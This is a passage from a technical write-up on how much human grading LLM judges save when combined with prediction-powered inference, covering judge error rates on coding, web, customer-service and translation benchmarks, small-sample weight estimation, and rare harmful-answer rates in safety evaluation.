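In both datasets, the judges' gain when comparing two agents was a little under half their gain when measuring one (a median of 45% on web tasks and 47% on coding issues). The reduction was similar in both, so it doesn't explain why the coding judges saved less human grading. They saved less mainly because they were worse at telling success from failure.

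The judges accepted far too many patches that failed the tests. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of failed patches and wrongly rejected 13% of successful ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash also accepted about 66% of failed patches and rejected 10% of successful ones, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% and rejected 22%. On the chosen version pairs, the median Youden index was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge, compared with 0.85 in the running example.

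The one-agent formula shows that such verdicts save little human grading. For an agent that fixes 65% of issues, the efficiency factor is 1.17 with GPT-6 Sol's median error rates and 1.07 with GPT-5 mini's, even though GPT-5 mini recognises 87% of the successful patches.

The judges' tendency to accept more failed patches from stronger agents made this worse. An agent's success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with how often the judges accepted its failed patches, relative to other agents' failures on the same issues. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but this increase was smaller, so the Youden index fell as agents improved (rank correlation −0.75). Developers mostly want to compare their newest and strongest agents, which these judges assess least well.

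The pattern appeared again in eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, where the rank correlation with false acceptance was 0.94. These configurations worked on the same 250 issues, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for other coding problems. Similarly, all 15 web judges accepted failed attempts by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, more often.

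The main pattern may arise because failed patches from stronger agents look more like correct ones. More persuasive descriptions from those agents don't explain it, because the judges in the main study saw only the patches. Li also tested the effect of descriptions by randomly varying whether the judge saw the agent's final message along with its patch. The message changed false acceptance by no more than 1.5 points for any judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

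Random variation in the verdicts reduced the saving further. When Li resubmitted 100 of the patches, each judge repeated its earlier verdict on only 86 to 91. Some of the changes may have come from providers updating the judges. An evaluator could reduce any random variation by averaging several verdicts from the same judge, though this would require more judge calls.

A judge's errors on the two agents' attempts were correlated, with a median correlation of 0.22 on web tasks, and this recovered part of the loss. Li gives no average for the coding judges, but working backwards from the short formula for the paired factor suggests a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

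The more general version of that formula predicted a mean paired factor of 1.42 on web tasks, but the observed mean was 1.30. The shortfall is consistent with the web judges' lower Youden index on tasks where the two agents' results differed. On coding issues, the formula predicted 1.080 and the observed value was 1.084. This close match may be partly luck, since the formula assumes that judges have equal error rates on both agents, which was not true of these judges.

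### Calibrating on the previous version

Li also tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on new versions, using the judge's error rates on the old ones. On the coding pairs, the average error in the estimated gap was 3.8 points with the raw verdicts and 19.5 points after the correction. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair. In about a third of the combinations, it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li had to clip to the possible range.

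The correction increased error so much because the Youden indices were low, and dividing by a low index magnifies both differential error and sampling noise. To separate these two causes, Li simulated judges that treated all agents alike on each task. The correction multiplied the simulated judges' average error by 1.7 and the real judges' by 5.2, so noise alone cannot account for the result.

The average error for a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the 87% of patches for which all four judges returned verdicts. On web tasks, where the judges were better, the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

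Dividing the raw gap by a Youden index measured on the sampled tasks themselves did not solve the problem either. On web tasks, this method's typical error stayed near 6 points however many tasks were sampled, while the tuned estimator's error fell to 1.8 points with 160 tasks.

### Customer-service agents

LLM judges saved almost no human grading on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer change an airline booking or a retail order. The benchmark checks whether the customer database ends in the correct state. Li had four LLM judges assess all 1,240 conversations produced when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 tasks four times.

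The median correlation between the judge's and the benchmark's paired differences was 0.19 for airline tasks and 0.14 for retail tasks, and the mean efficiency factors were 1.04 and 1.07. With 40 retail tasks, the judge narrowed the interval only from 17.3 to 16.7 points. The correlation varied widely between judges. Over all the tasks, it was 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5, which would save about 12% of the grades, and zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

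Part of the problem was that the judges' instructions covered the agents' written policy, which the benchmark ignored. GPT-6 Sol applied the policy strictly and rejected 79% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. GPT-5 mini was lenient and accepted 57% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. An evaluator can avoid some of this loss by giving the judge the same rubric as the human graders.

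The correction still produced reliable intervals. With 20 to 80 graded tasks, 92% to 94% of the tuned intervals contained the true gap, whereas intervals from the raw verdicts contained it in only half of the retail comparisons.

On these tasks, combining the judges' verdicts also made the raw comparison more accurate, because the judges erred in opposite directions. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the error in the raw gap was 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. A majority vote did not help on coding issues, where all three judges favoured the stronger agents.

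### Translation systems

For a pair of translation systems, the share of human scores that a metric saves is the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences. Gao and colleagues averaged this share over all pairs of systems and call the average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

The table gives the ratio as a percentage for three kinds of metric on the six translation datasets. The best metrics all come from the MetricX and COMET families, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. GEMBA uses a general-purpose LLM to assess the translation. BLEU, a much older metric, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation.

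| Dataset | Best metric | GEMBA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 15.5% | – | 1.3% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 13.5% | – | 1.4% |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 9.3% | – | 0.5% |
| 2023 English–Chinese | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| 2023 Japanese–English | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Even a saving of 18.6% corresponds to an efficiency factor of only 1.23. The best trained metric saved more than GEMBA in all three datasets that include both, and roughly twice as much in one. If human grades for the task already exist, a judge trained on them may therefore be a better choice than a general-purpose LLM.

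Gao and colleagues checked the ratio against actual savings. They used repeated sampling to find how many human-scored texts a test needed, with and without each metric, to have an 80% chance of detecting each true gap. Across metrics, the correlation between the ratio and the total number of human scores saved was 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset, so the ratio is a good guide to which metric will save the most. The number saved on a particular comparison also depends on how hard the gap is to detect, because a metric can save few human scores when a test needs only a few without it.

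A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still save little human grading. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's average scores for the 17 systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the average human scores, yet BLEU would have saved only 1.6% of the human grading. The correlation is high because averaging over hundreds of texts removes most of the metric's noise and leaves the large differences between good and bad systems. The correction saves grading only if the metric also identifies the texts on which one system did better than the other.

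The coding judges' rankings of the 35 agents also agreed fairly well with the tests (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79), but the judges saved only 8% of the labels. Reproducing a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed to compare two similar models.

### What the reference grades measured

None of these datasets contains human grades of harm. The judges were compared against experts' opinions on whether a web task succeeded, the results of software tests, the final state of a database and human scores for translation quality. The formulas apply to any of these, but the savings depend on how well a judge can recognise the quality being measured. A judge that only has to recognise a harmful answer might do better than one that has to predict whether a patch works without running it.

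Errors in the reference grades also affect the measured savings. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of 489 patches with access to the maintainers' fix but not to the test results or verdicts. Its assessments differed from the test results on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted and 49% of the successful patches that most judges had rejected, but on only 3% of the patches where the judges and tests all agreed. Some apparent judge errors may be test errors, in which case the judges would save more when measured against a more accurate reference. GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, so its review can't establish how many of these errors came from the tests.

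Disagreement between human graders does not seem to explain all of the shortfall on web tasks. Two experts agreed on 89% of the 84 attempts they both assessed (Cohen's kappa 0.78). If a judge matched the main expert as well as the second expert did, its correlation for one agent would be about 0.78 and its efficiency factor about 2.5, well above the observed mean of 1.64.

### When a judge can save more than half

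Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when an evaluator measures one model, using a judge no more accurate than that model can save at most half the human grades (an efficiency factor of at most 2). More judge verdicts do not raise this limit.

The theorem's limit applies when the judge agrees with people on at least 50% of the model's answers, but that agreement rate is no higher than the model's score. In a safety test, the score is the share of answers that people grade harmless, so an agreement rate no higher than the score means that the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's harmful rate.

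The factor of 2 comes from counting the judge's flags. The judge's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the harmful answers are the ones it misses plus the ones it catches. Misses count toward both totals, so if there are at least as many errors as harmful answers, there are at least as many false alarms as harmful answers caught. At most half of the flagged answers are then harmful.

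The best weight λ for one model is the harmful rate among flagged answers minus the rate among unflagged ones, so it cannot exceed one half either. The squared correlation between human grades and verdicts is

ρ² = λ × J,

because λ is their covariance divided by the variance of the verdicts, and J is the same covariance divided by the variance of the human grades. Since J is at most 1, ρ² is at most one half, and the efficiency factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

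The limit does not apply to the judge in the running example, which has a factor of 2.26, because the judge is wrong on 5.5% of answers, less than the model's harmful rate of 10%. If the harmful rate fell to 5% and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, the judge would be wrong on 5.25% of answers. The limit would then apply, and the factor would be 1.69. Replacing a model with a safer one can therefore make the limit apply to a judge that was good enough for the older model.

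Dorner and colleagues also extend the result to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε. In the running example, ε is 0.55, so the limit is about 3.6.

The limit on the factor assumes that the evaluator draws the human-graded answers uniformly at random and that each human grade is yes or no. For yes/no verdicts from the judge, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit for every unbiased estimator that uses only these grades and verdicts. For scores from the judge, the limit applies to the tuned estimator, and the agreement rate has to allow for the judge's uncertainty.

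In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, models from 2023 and 2024 judged one another, with one model's answers serving as the answer key for another. This usually reduced the human grading needed by a factor of less than 2, even when the judge was better than the model it judged. The factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

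Replacing yes/no verdicts with the probability the judge gave to each answer raised the factor in every MMLU test. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators who can obtain such probabilities should consider using them, although in Li's coding comparisons, the probabilities that individual judges stated in their replies were not consistently better than their yes/no verdicts.

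The theorem concerns a grade with two possible values, so it does not cover the difference between two models, D, which can be −1, 0 or +1. The paired efficiency formula shows that a comparison can exceed the limit even when the limit holds for each model. For example, a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 grades two models with harmful rates of 10%. The judge is wrong on exactly 10% of answers, so the limit applies to each model, and the one-model factor is 1.64. With r = 0.5, the paired factor rises above the limit of 2 once the error correlation exceeds 0.68.

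Such a high error correlation would be unusual on the evidence so far. On web tasks, the judge's errors were typically no more correlated than the models' outcomes. When that is true, the paired factor can't exceed the one-model factor under the formula's assumptions, so a limit of 2 for each model also holds for the comparison.

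## What a small human subsample costs

The efficiency factors so far assume that the evaluator knows the best weight λ for the judge's contribution. In practice, the evaluator must either choose a weight before grading starts or estimate one from the graded prompts. When n is small, both options leave the comparison less certain than the formulas suggest, for different reasons.

### A weight chosen before grading

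If the evaluator fixes λ in advance, the estimator is unbiased and its variance formula is exact at any n. But the formula uses the variance of D − λG across the whole pool, which the evaluator can only estimate from the graded prompts.

In the running example, with r_eps = 0.22, the human difference D and the judge's difference G are unequal on about 8% of prompts. A subsample of 20 has an 18% chance of containing none of these prompts. The untuned estimator (λ = 1) then has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval is a single point, although the true standard error is 6.4 points. A subsample of 100 almost always contains some of these prompts, but the estimated variance is still typically off by about a third. For normally distributed data, it would be off by only 14%.

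Arawjo suggests a safeguard for cases where the judge agrees with people on every graded answer. The evaluator adds two invented answers per model to the graded set, one that the judge misses and one that it wrongly flags, and discloses this. The average judge error stays at zero, but the interval gets some width.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors also assumes that the estimated variance is exact. Student's t-distribution allows for error in that estimate and gives multipliers of 2.09 for 20 prompts, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. This adjustment is exact for normal data, but if the estimated standard error is zero, the interval still has zero width.

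A fixed weight doesn't have to be very accurate. Because the variance is quadratic in λ, a weight that is half or one and a half times the best one still achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in variance. Any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower variance than human grades alone. The best weight is 0.52 in the running example, and it was roughly 0.4 for Li's web judges and 0.25 for the coding judges. A weight of 0.3 would achieve 82%, 94% and 96% of the possible reduction in these cases. In the running example, it gives an efficiency factor of 1.57 at any sample size, compared with 1.81 for the best weight. The evaluator could take such a weight from an earlier comparison that used the same judge, but not from the grades used in the estimate itself.

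### Estimating the weight from the same grades

PPI++ estimates λ from the graded sample. Its inventors wrote that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows large. With a small sample, the evaluator has to use the same few grades both to estimate the gap and to decide how much weight to give the judge.

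Mani and colleagues calculate what this costs when the pool is very large. If D and G are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the tuned estimator's variance, as a share of the variance from people alone, is

(1 − ρ²) + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The first term is the result with the best weight, and the second is the variance added by estimating that weight. With a useless judge (ρ = 0), estimating the weight raises the variance by 1/(n − 1), which is about 5% with 20 graded prompts and 1% with 100. At the running example's paired correlation of 0.67, the efficiency factor would fall from 1.81 to 1.76 with 100 graded prompts and to 1.59 with 20.

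Tuning reduces the variance only if this expression is below 1, which requires

ρ > 1/√(n − 2).

The correlation can also be negative, in which case the rule applies to its absolute size.

Cross-fitting uses separate grades to estimate a weight and to apply it. The evaluator splits the graded prompts into halves, estimates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. Each weight comes from only n/2 prompts, so the judge has to be better before tuning helps. For normally distributed data, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

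| Graded prompts, n | Smallest useful correlation, weight from all the grades | Smallest useful correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The first column of thresholds hardly changes if the pool is limited to 2,000. Mani and colleagues trace the underlying result for normally distributed data to a 1981 paper by Lavenberg and Welch on computer simulations.

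When comparing two models, these thresholds apply to the correlation between D and G, not to the judge's correlation with people on one model's answers. Li's coding judges had a median correlation of 0.31 for one agent but only 0.21 for paired differences. At 0.31, tuning would appear to help from 13 graded tasks onward, but at 0.21 it takes 25, or 50 with cross-fitting. The web judges' median paired correlation of 0.46 exceeds every threshold in the table.

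### Yes/no grades need more prompts

These thresholds are too optimistic for grades of harm, because D is zero on most prompts. Mani and colleagues also derive the exact variance of the cross-fitted estimator for any distribution. When the two models are equally harmful and the judge treats them alike, it simplifies to

[Var(D) − C²/Var(G) + M/Var(G)]/n.

Here C is the true covariance between D and G, and M is the average squared error in estimating it from half the graded prompts. The judge makes the estimate worse if M is larger than C², because the covariance is then too uncertain to be useful.

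With yes/no grades, the estimated covariance depends on the few prompts where the human grades and the judge's grades both differ between the models. In the running example, a set of ten prompts contains fewer than one of these on average. If a ten-prompt half contains none, its estimated weight is zero. If it contains one, and the human and judge grades mark the same answer as harmful, the weight is usually about 0.7. With two such prompts, the weight is at least 1.2, more than twice the best weight.

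The next table applies the exact formula to the running example and compares the result to that for normally distributed data with the same correlation.

| Graded prompts, n | Efficiency factor with cross-fitting, normal data | Efficiency factor with cross-fitting, yes/no grades |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.71 | 1.51 |
| 200 | 1.76 | 1.64 |

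With 20 graded prompts, cross-fitting gives 11% more variance than the human grades alone, even though this judge is good. A judge that grades at random would give the same increase. Cross-fitting breaks even at 26 graded prompts, compared with 10 for normal data. Even with 100, it does slightly worse than a fixed weight of 0.3.

Mani and colleagues' experiments on real data show a similar gap. Each experiment drew 50,000 random samples from a large set of yes/no labels to measure the estimators' errors. In a protein dataset, predictions based on AlphaFold had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The rule for normal data implies that tuning should help from 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting, but it actually took 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting. In a dataset of galaxy images, tuning began to help at 6 labels, or 12 with cross-fitting. These experiments estimated the average for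 a single group, so the thresholds for comparing two models could be higher.

When one model's answers are graded yes/no, an evaluator can work out in advance which estimator is likely to be best by guessing three quantities: the share of answers the judge flags, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and the share of unflagged answers that are harmless. Mani and colleagues illustrate this with a range of plausible judges. With 20 labels, no single estimator is best for every judge in the range, but with 50, the tuned estimator is.

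Some of the instability arises because Mani and colleagues' exact formula divides the covariance from the graded sample by the variance of the judge's verdicts in the whole pool. The ordinary regression slope divides it by their variance in the graded sample. If that sample happens to contain many prompts on which G is not zero, the slope's numerator and denominator both tend to rise, so the weight changes less. For normally distributed data, the slope has the same break-even correlation but loses less efficiency when the judge is good. At the running example's correlation, with 20 graded prompts all used to estimate the weight, the efficiency factor is 1.71 with the slope and 1.59 with the exact formula.

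### Bias in the estimate

Estimating the weight without cross-fitting can also bias the estimate. When a subsample has unusually many flagged answers, the estimator adjusts the human result downward, and the weight tends to be large because the covariance tends to be large. When a subsample has too few flags, the estimator adjusts the result upward, but the weight tends to be small. The downward adjustments are therefore too strong and the upward ones too weak.

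Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for this bias. For one model and a yes/no judge, it reduces to

−λ(1 − 2Z̄)/n,

where λ is the best weight and Z̄ is the share of the pool that the judge flags. In the running example, the estimated harmful rate would on average be 0.5 points too low with 100 graded answers and 2.4 points too low with 20. The second figure is nearly a quarter of the true rate.

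Using the regression slope removes almost all of this bias. With a yes/no judge, the estimator then averages the harmful rates among the flagged and unflagged answers that people graded, weighting each rate by its group's share of the pool. This is unbiased as long as people have graded some answers from both groups.

The bias matters much less in a comparison. When the models are equally harmful and the judge has the same error rates for both, positive and negative differences are equally likely, so the bias is zero. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly flags 8% of B's harmless answers and 5% of A's, the bias is about 0.1 points with 20 prompts.

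### Intervals that are too narrow

The more serious problem for comparisons is that the evaluator will underestimate the uncertainty. Choosing the weight that best fits the graded sample makes the leftover variation look smaller than it is in the pool, and the usual calculation treats that weight as if the evaluator had known it in advance.

For normal data, the average estimated variance, again as a share of the variance from people alone, is

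(1 − ρ²) − (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The estimate subtracts the second term, which is the extra variance from tuning, but the true variance adds it, so the estimate is too low by twice that term. In the running example, this would make the standard error about 13% too small with 20 prompts and 3% with 100.

Mani and colleagues prove that the tuned estimator's variance, when estimated the usual way, is never larger than the estimated variance from human grades alone. The tuned interval will therefore look better even if the judge's verdicts are random, so an evaluator can't compare the two intervals' widths to decide whether the judge helped.

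In the protein experiment with 20 labels, only 87% of the 95% intervals computed without cross-fitting contained the true value. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and did about as well as those from human labels alone. When the researchers added noise to the predictions, reducing the correlation to 0.48, the intervals without cross-fitting still contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

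Gao and colleagues measured the same problem as a rate of false positives. They simulated pairs of translation systems with no true difference, using 20 human-scored texts and 800 scored only by a metric. For each pair, they checked whether the first system was better, using a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. They ran the test 10,000 times in each setting, first with estimated variances and covariance and then with the true values. They also tried a permutation test, which does not assume a normal distribution.

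| Correlation of D and G | Distribution of scores | Estimated variances | True variances | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Normal | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | Many extreme values | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.7 | Normal | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | Many extreme values | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

Most of the excess in false positives comes from estimating the variances and covariance, since it disappears when the test uses their true values. The excess is larger for the better metric because a higher correlation leaves less variance, so similar estimation errors matter more. Tests on human scores alone gave at most 5.9% false positives. A good judge can therefore make false positives more likely when the evaluator has few human grades and uses the standard formula.

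The underestimate was probably small in the same study's experiment on real translations, where the metrics' paired correlations were mostly low and the intervals stayed reliable. The underestimate may help explain why the coverage of Li's intervals fell to about 90% with 20 graded tasks.

### One weight or two

Tuning each model separately raises the running example's variance by about 5% even when both weights are known, because neither is the best weight for the gap. Estimating two weights instead of one also roughly doubles the variance that estimation adds. Under the formulas for normal data, switching from one shared weight to two lowers the efficiency factor from 1.59 to 1.37 with 20 prompts (16% more variance) and from 1.76 to 1.64 with 100 prompts (7% more).

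A separate weight for each model could be worthwhile if the judge were much more accurate on one model than on the other. The evaluator would need to choose the two weights together to minimise the variance of the estimated gap, and would need enough graded prompts to estimate both. With only a few dozen graded prompts, a single weight for the paired difference is safer.

### Stabilising the weight

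Cross-fitting removes the bias and gives more reliable confidence intervals, but it makes the weight noisier. In Mani and colleagues' protein experiment, the estimator without cross-fitting usually had the smaller error, despite its bias. An evaluator could reduce the added noise by splitting the prompts into ten parts instead of two and estimating each weight from 90% of them.

A different approach is to pull the estimated weight toward a safer value. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++ could do worse than human labels alone when labels were scarce. They treated λ as a regression slope and borrowed a standard remedy for noisy slopes, ridge regression. In the notation used here, the weight becomes

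λ = Cov(D, G)/(Var(G) + α),

where α is a positive number that makes the weight smaller. The evaluator chooses α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts grades left out of the fit. This accepts a little bias in return for a steadier weight.

Eyre and Madras applied the method to scientific datasets and to more than 50,000 language model answers that people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. For the refusals, they repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, then compared each estimate with the refusal rate in the full dataset. On the scientific datasets, their methods matched or beat human labels alone.

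They also proposed replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. This could help if the judge gives graded scores, but a line does just as well with yes/no verdicts. The curve also can't predict the difference between two models' grades, because that difference can be negative, so a comparison would need a separate curve for each model.

One widely used PPI package already reduces the weight λ in cruder ways. Eyre and Madras note that it restricts λ to between 0 and 1 and divides the covariance by n instead of n − 1. The upper limit prevents the worst overestimates of λ, but a judge that is usually wrong would need a negative weight, which the package would set to 0, leaving the judge's scores unused.

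Evalstats, the software that Arawjo released, resamples the graded items to measure how much the estimated weight varies, and uses the result to set how far it shrinks the weight toward a target estimated from the same items. The adjustment gets smaller as the number of graded items grows. Evalstats also accounts for the uncertainty in the weight when it calculates the interval, which ridge regression alone does not do.

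Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests in more than 2,000 simulated settings each, varying the judge's bias and noise but with no true difference between groups. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% when the human-graded items were a random sample. The study validated only two of the nine tests for yes/no grades, and both are versions of the t-test. The results support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the improvement comes from shrinking the weight and how much from widening the interval.

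### Better intervals and tests

An evaluator who uses the regression slope as the weight can get a better interval from an ordinary regression formula. The tuned estimate is then the height of the fitted line at the judge's average difference for the whole pool, Ḡ. The interval is

estimate ± t × s × √[1/n + (Ḡ − ḡ)²/Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²].

Here s is the standard deviation of the human differences around the line, calculated by dividing by n − 2 instead of n, and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The second term under the root covers the uncertainty in the slope, which the usual PPI interval leaves out. This term grows when the subsample is unrepresentative, because the estimate then relies more on the slope. For a large pool, the interval is exact if the human differences are normally distributed around the line with constant variance. Human grades of harm don't meet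 that condition, so the interval is only approximate for a small safety sample.

Bootstrap intervals are not a safe alternative for small samples. In Arawjo's simulations of uncorrected comparisons with yes/no grades, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

The permutation test of Gao and colleagues avoids both the normal approximation and the variance formula. It first subtracts the average G from every prompt's G, so that a judge's constant preference for one model doesn't affect the result. In each of 1,000 rounds, it randomly keeps or reverses the signs of D and G together for each prompt, then re-estimates the weight and recalculates the gap. The p-value is approximately the share of rounds that produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

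The test assumes that, if the models are equally good, reversing the signs of both D and G gives an equally likely result. For D alone, yes/no grades satisfy this assumption because equal harmful rates make +1 and −1 equally common. For D and G together, it can fail when the judge has different error rates on the two models. The simulations that gave nearly exact false-positive rates used symmetric data, so they don't show how much different error rates would affect the test.

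The permutation test detected fewer real differences than the standard test, especially in small samples. Some of the standard test's apparent advantage comes from its excess false positives. The permutation test also gives only a p-value, so the evaluator still needs an interval to show how large the gap might be.

With 20 or 30 graded prompts, a modest weight fixed in advance is probably the best choice, because it keeps most of the gain and avoids the error from estimating the weight. Estimating the weight by regression becomes more attractive as the subsample approaches 100 prompts, particularly if the evaluator has no earlier data on the judge.

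### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo's practical guidelines are much stricter than the thresholds of Mani and colleagues. Evalstats gives no corrected results for fewer than 15 human-graded items, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model. He considers a judge worthwhile when the squared correlation ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below about 0.2. With 30 prompts, Mani and colleagues' threshold of ρ = 0.19 corresponds to a ρ² of 0.036.

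The two sets of thresholds differ because Mani and colleagues ask when the judge reduces the variance at all, while Arawjo asks when the reduction justifies the work of building and checking a judge. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 items, a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective size of the human sample by 1.57 on average and by at least 1.36. At a ρ² of 0.2, the average gain in the least favourable setting was only 6%. For normal data and 30 graded prompts, Mani and colleagues' formula gives efficiency factors of 1.54 at a ρ² of 0.4 and 1.19 at 0.2, so the two sets of findings don't really conflict.

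A judge with a ρ² of 0.1 may therefore still be useful if its verdicts already exist, but it would do little to justify starting an automated grading project. The relevant correlation is between D and G. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.56 for one model and 0.45 for the comparison, both high enough to justify using it. If the two models' outcomes had a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the ρ² for the comparison would fall to 0.24, close to the level at which Arawjo recommends abandoning the judge.

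The minimum of 15 is also approximate. Arawjo chose it partly because false positives were hardest to control at that size and partly because of Eyre and Madras's results with few labels. For the yes/no comparison in the running example, 15 prompts would be too few for cross-fitting to help.

A small subsample can't reliably show whether a judge meets the thresholds. If 30 graded prompts give an estimated ρ² of 0.4, the usual 95% interval for normal data runs from about 0.12 to 0.65. With 100 prompts, it still runs from about 0.25 to 0.54. The evaluator should therefore rely on earlier data, where possible, to decide whether to use the judge, and keep to that decision. Choosing between the human-only and corrected results after seeing both would add error that neither result's interval includes.

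## Safety grading: rare harmful answers and unreliable judges

The running example's harmful rate of 10% is high for a recent model. Anthropic's published harmless rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 imply harmful rates of 5.3% and 3.7%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on about 6,000 prompts. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but an LLM judge marked only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers harmful, and the rate ranged from 1.5% to 6.2% across models. Such low rates make a judge less useful and the usual confidence intervals less reliable.

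### Why rare harm weakens the judge

Suppose the judge's true-positive rate stays at 0.90 and its false-positive rate at 0.05, but the harmful rate falls to 1%. People would then grade 20 of a model's 2,000 answers harmful. The judge would flag 18 of those 20 and 99 of the 1,980 harmless answers, so only 15% of its flags would be correct.

| Harmful rate | Share of flags that are correct | Variance of untuned estimator, as a multiple of people alone | Best weight, λ | Efficiency factor, tuned |
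|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2.26 |
| 5% | 49% | 1.07 | 0.48 | 1.69 |
| 3% | 36% | 1.70 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.86 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

The variance of the human grades falls almost in proportion to the harmful rate, from 0.09 to 0.0099. The variance of the judge errors hardly changes, because most of it comes from false alarms on harmless answers, which are now slightly more common. At a 1% harmful rate, the untuned difference estimator therefore has nearly five times the variance of human grading alone. With 100 graded answers, its standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for human grading alone and 0.9 for the tuned estimator.

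As a rough rule, the untuned estimator helps only if the judge makes fewer errors than there are harmful answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced PPI, gives a limit of about 9.5% for the judge's error rate when the outcome occurs in 10% of cases. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1% when the outcome occurs in 1% of cases.

An evaluator who wants a better judge for rare harms should first reduce the judge's false positives. If the judge caught every harmful answer but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the efficiency factor would rise only from 1.15 to 1.19. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.55% to restore the original factor of 2.26 at the old true-positive rate.

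Raw agreement is even less informative here than at 10%. The running judge matches the human grade on about 95% of answers, while a judge that never flagged anything would match it on 99%. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 90% of 400 answers, but the second disagreed with the first on 26 of the 62 answers that the first had marked unsafe.

Low harmful rates reduce the estimator's advantage more when it compares two models. If both have a harmful rate of 1%, with r = 0.5 and r_eps = 0.22, the paired efficiency factor is only 1.10, and the untuned estimator has 7.6 times the variance of human grading alone. The best weight falls to 0.10. A fixed weight of 0.3, which worked well at a 10% harmful rate, gives 23% more variance than human grading alone, so an evaluator should not reuse a weight from a test where harm was more common. The weight is also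 harder to estimate, because cross-fitting needs roughly 240 graded prompts before it helps, compared with 26 at the 10% rate.

Human grading also takes a lot of work at these rates. If A's harmful rate is 1% and B's is 2%, people would need to grade both models' answers to about 760 of the 2,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Miller's planning formula.

### Subsamples with no harmful answers

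When 20 of the 2,000 answers are harmful, a random subsample of 100 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The human-only estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, because all 100 grades are the same, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. The tuned estimator gives the same result, because its estimated weight is zero when the human grades don't vary. The usual human-only interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, mostly because of such samples.

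In this example's comparison, the two models' human grades differ on about 20 prompts, so there is again a 36% chance that D is zero on every graded prompt. The tuned estimate of the gap is then exactly zero, with a zero-width interval, even if one model is twice as harmful as the other.

The untuned estimator's interval collapses when the subsample contains no judge errors, which is more likely when the judge is good. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and the judge makes about 12 errors in the pool and flags 28 answers. There is a 54% chance that none of the errors falls in the subsample. The estimator would then put the harmful rate at 1.4%, with an interval of zero width, when the true rate is 1%.

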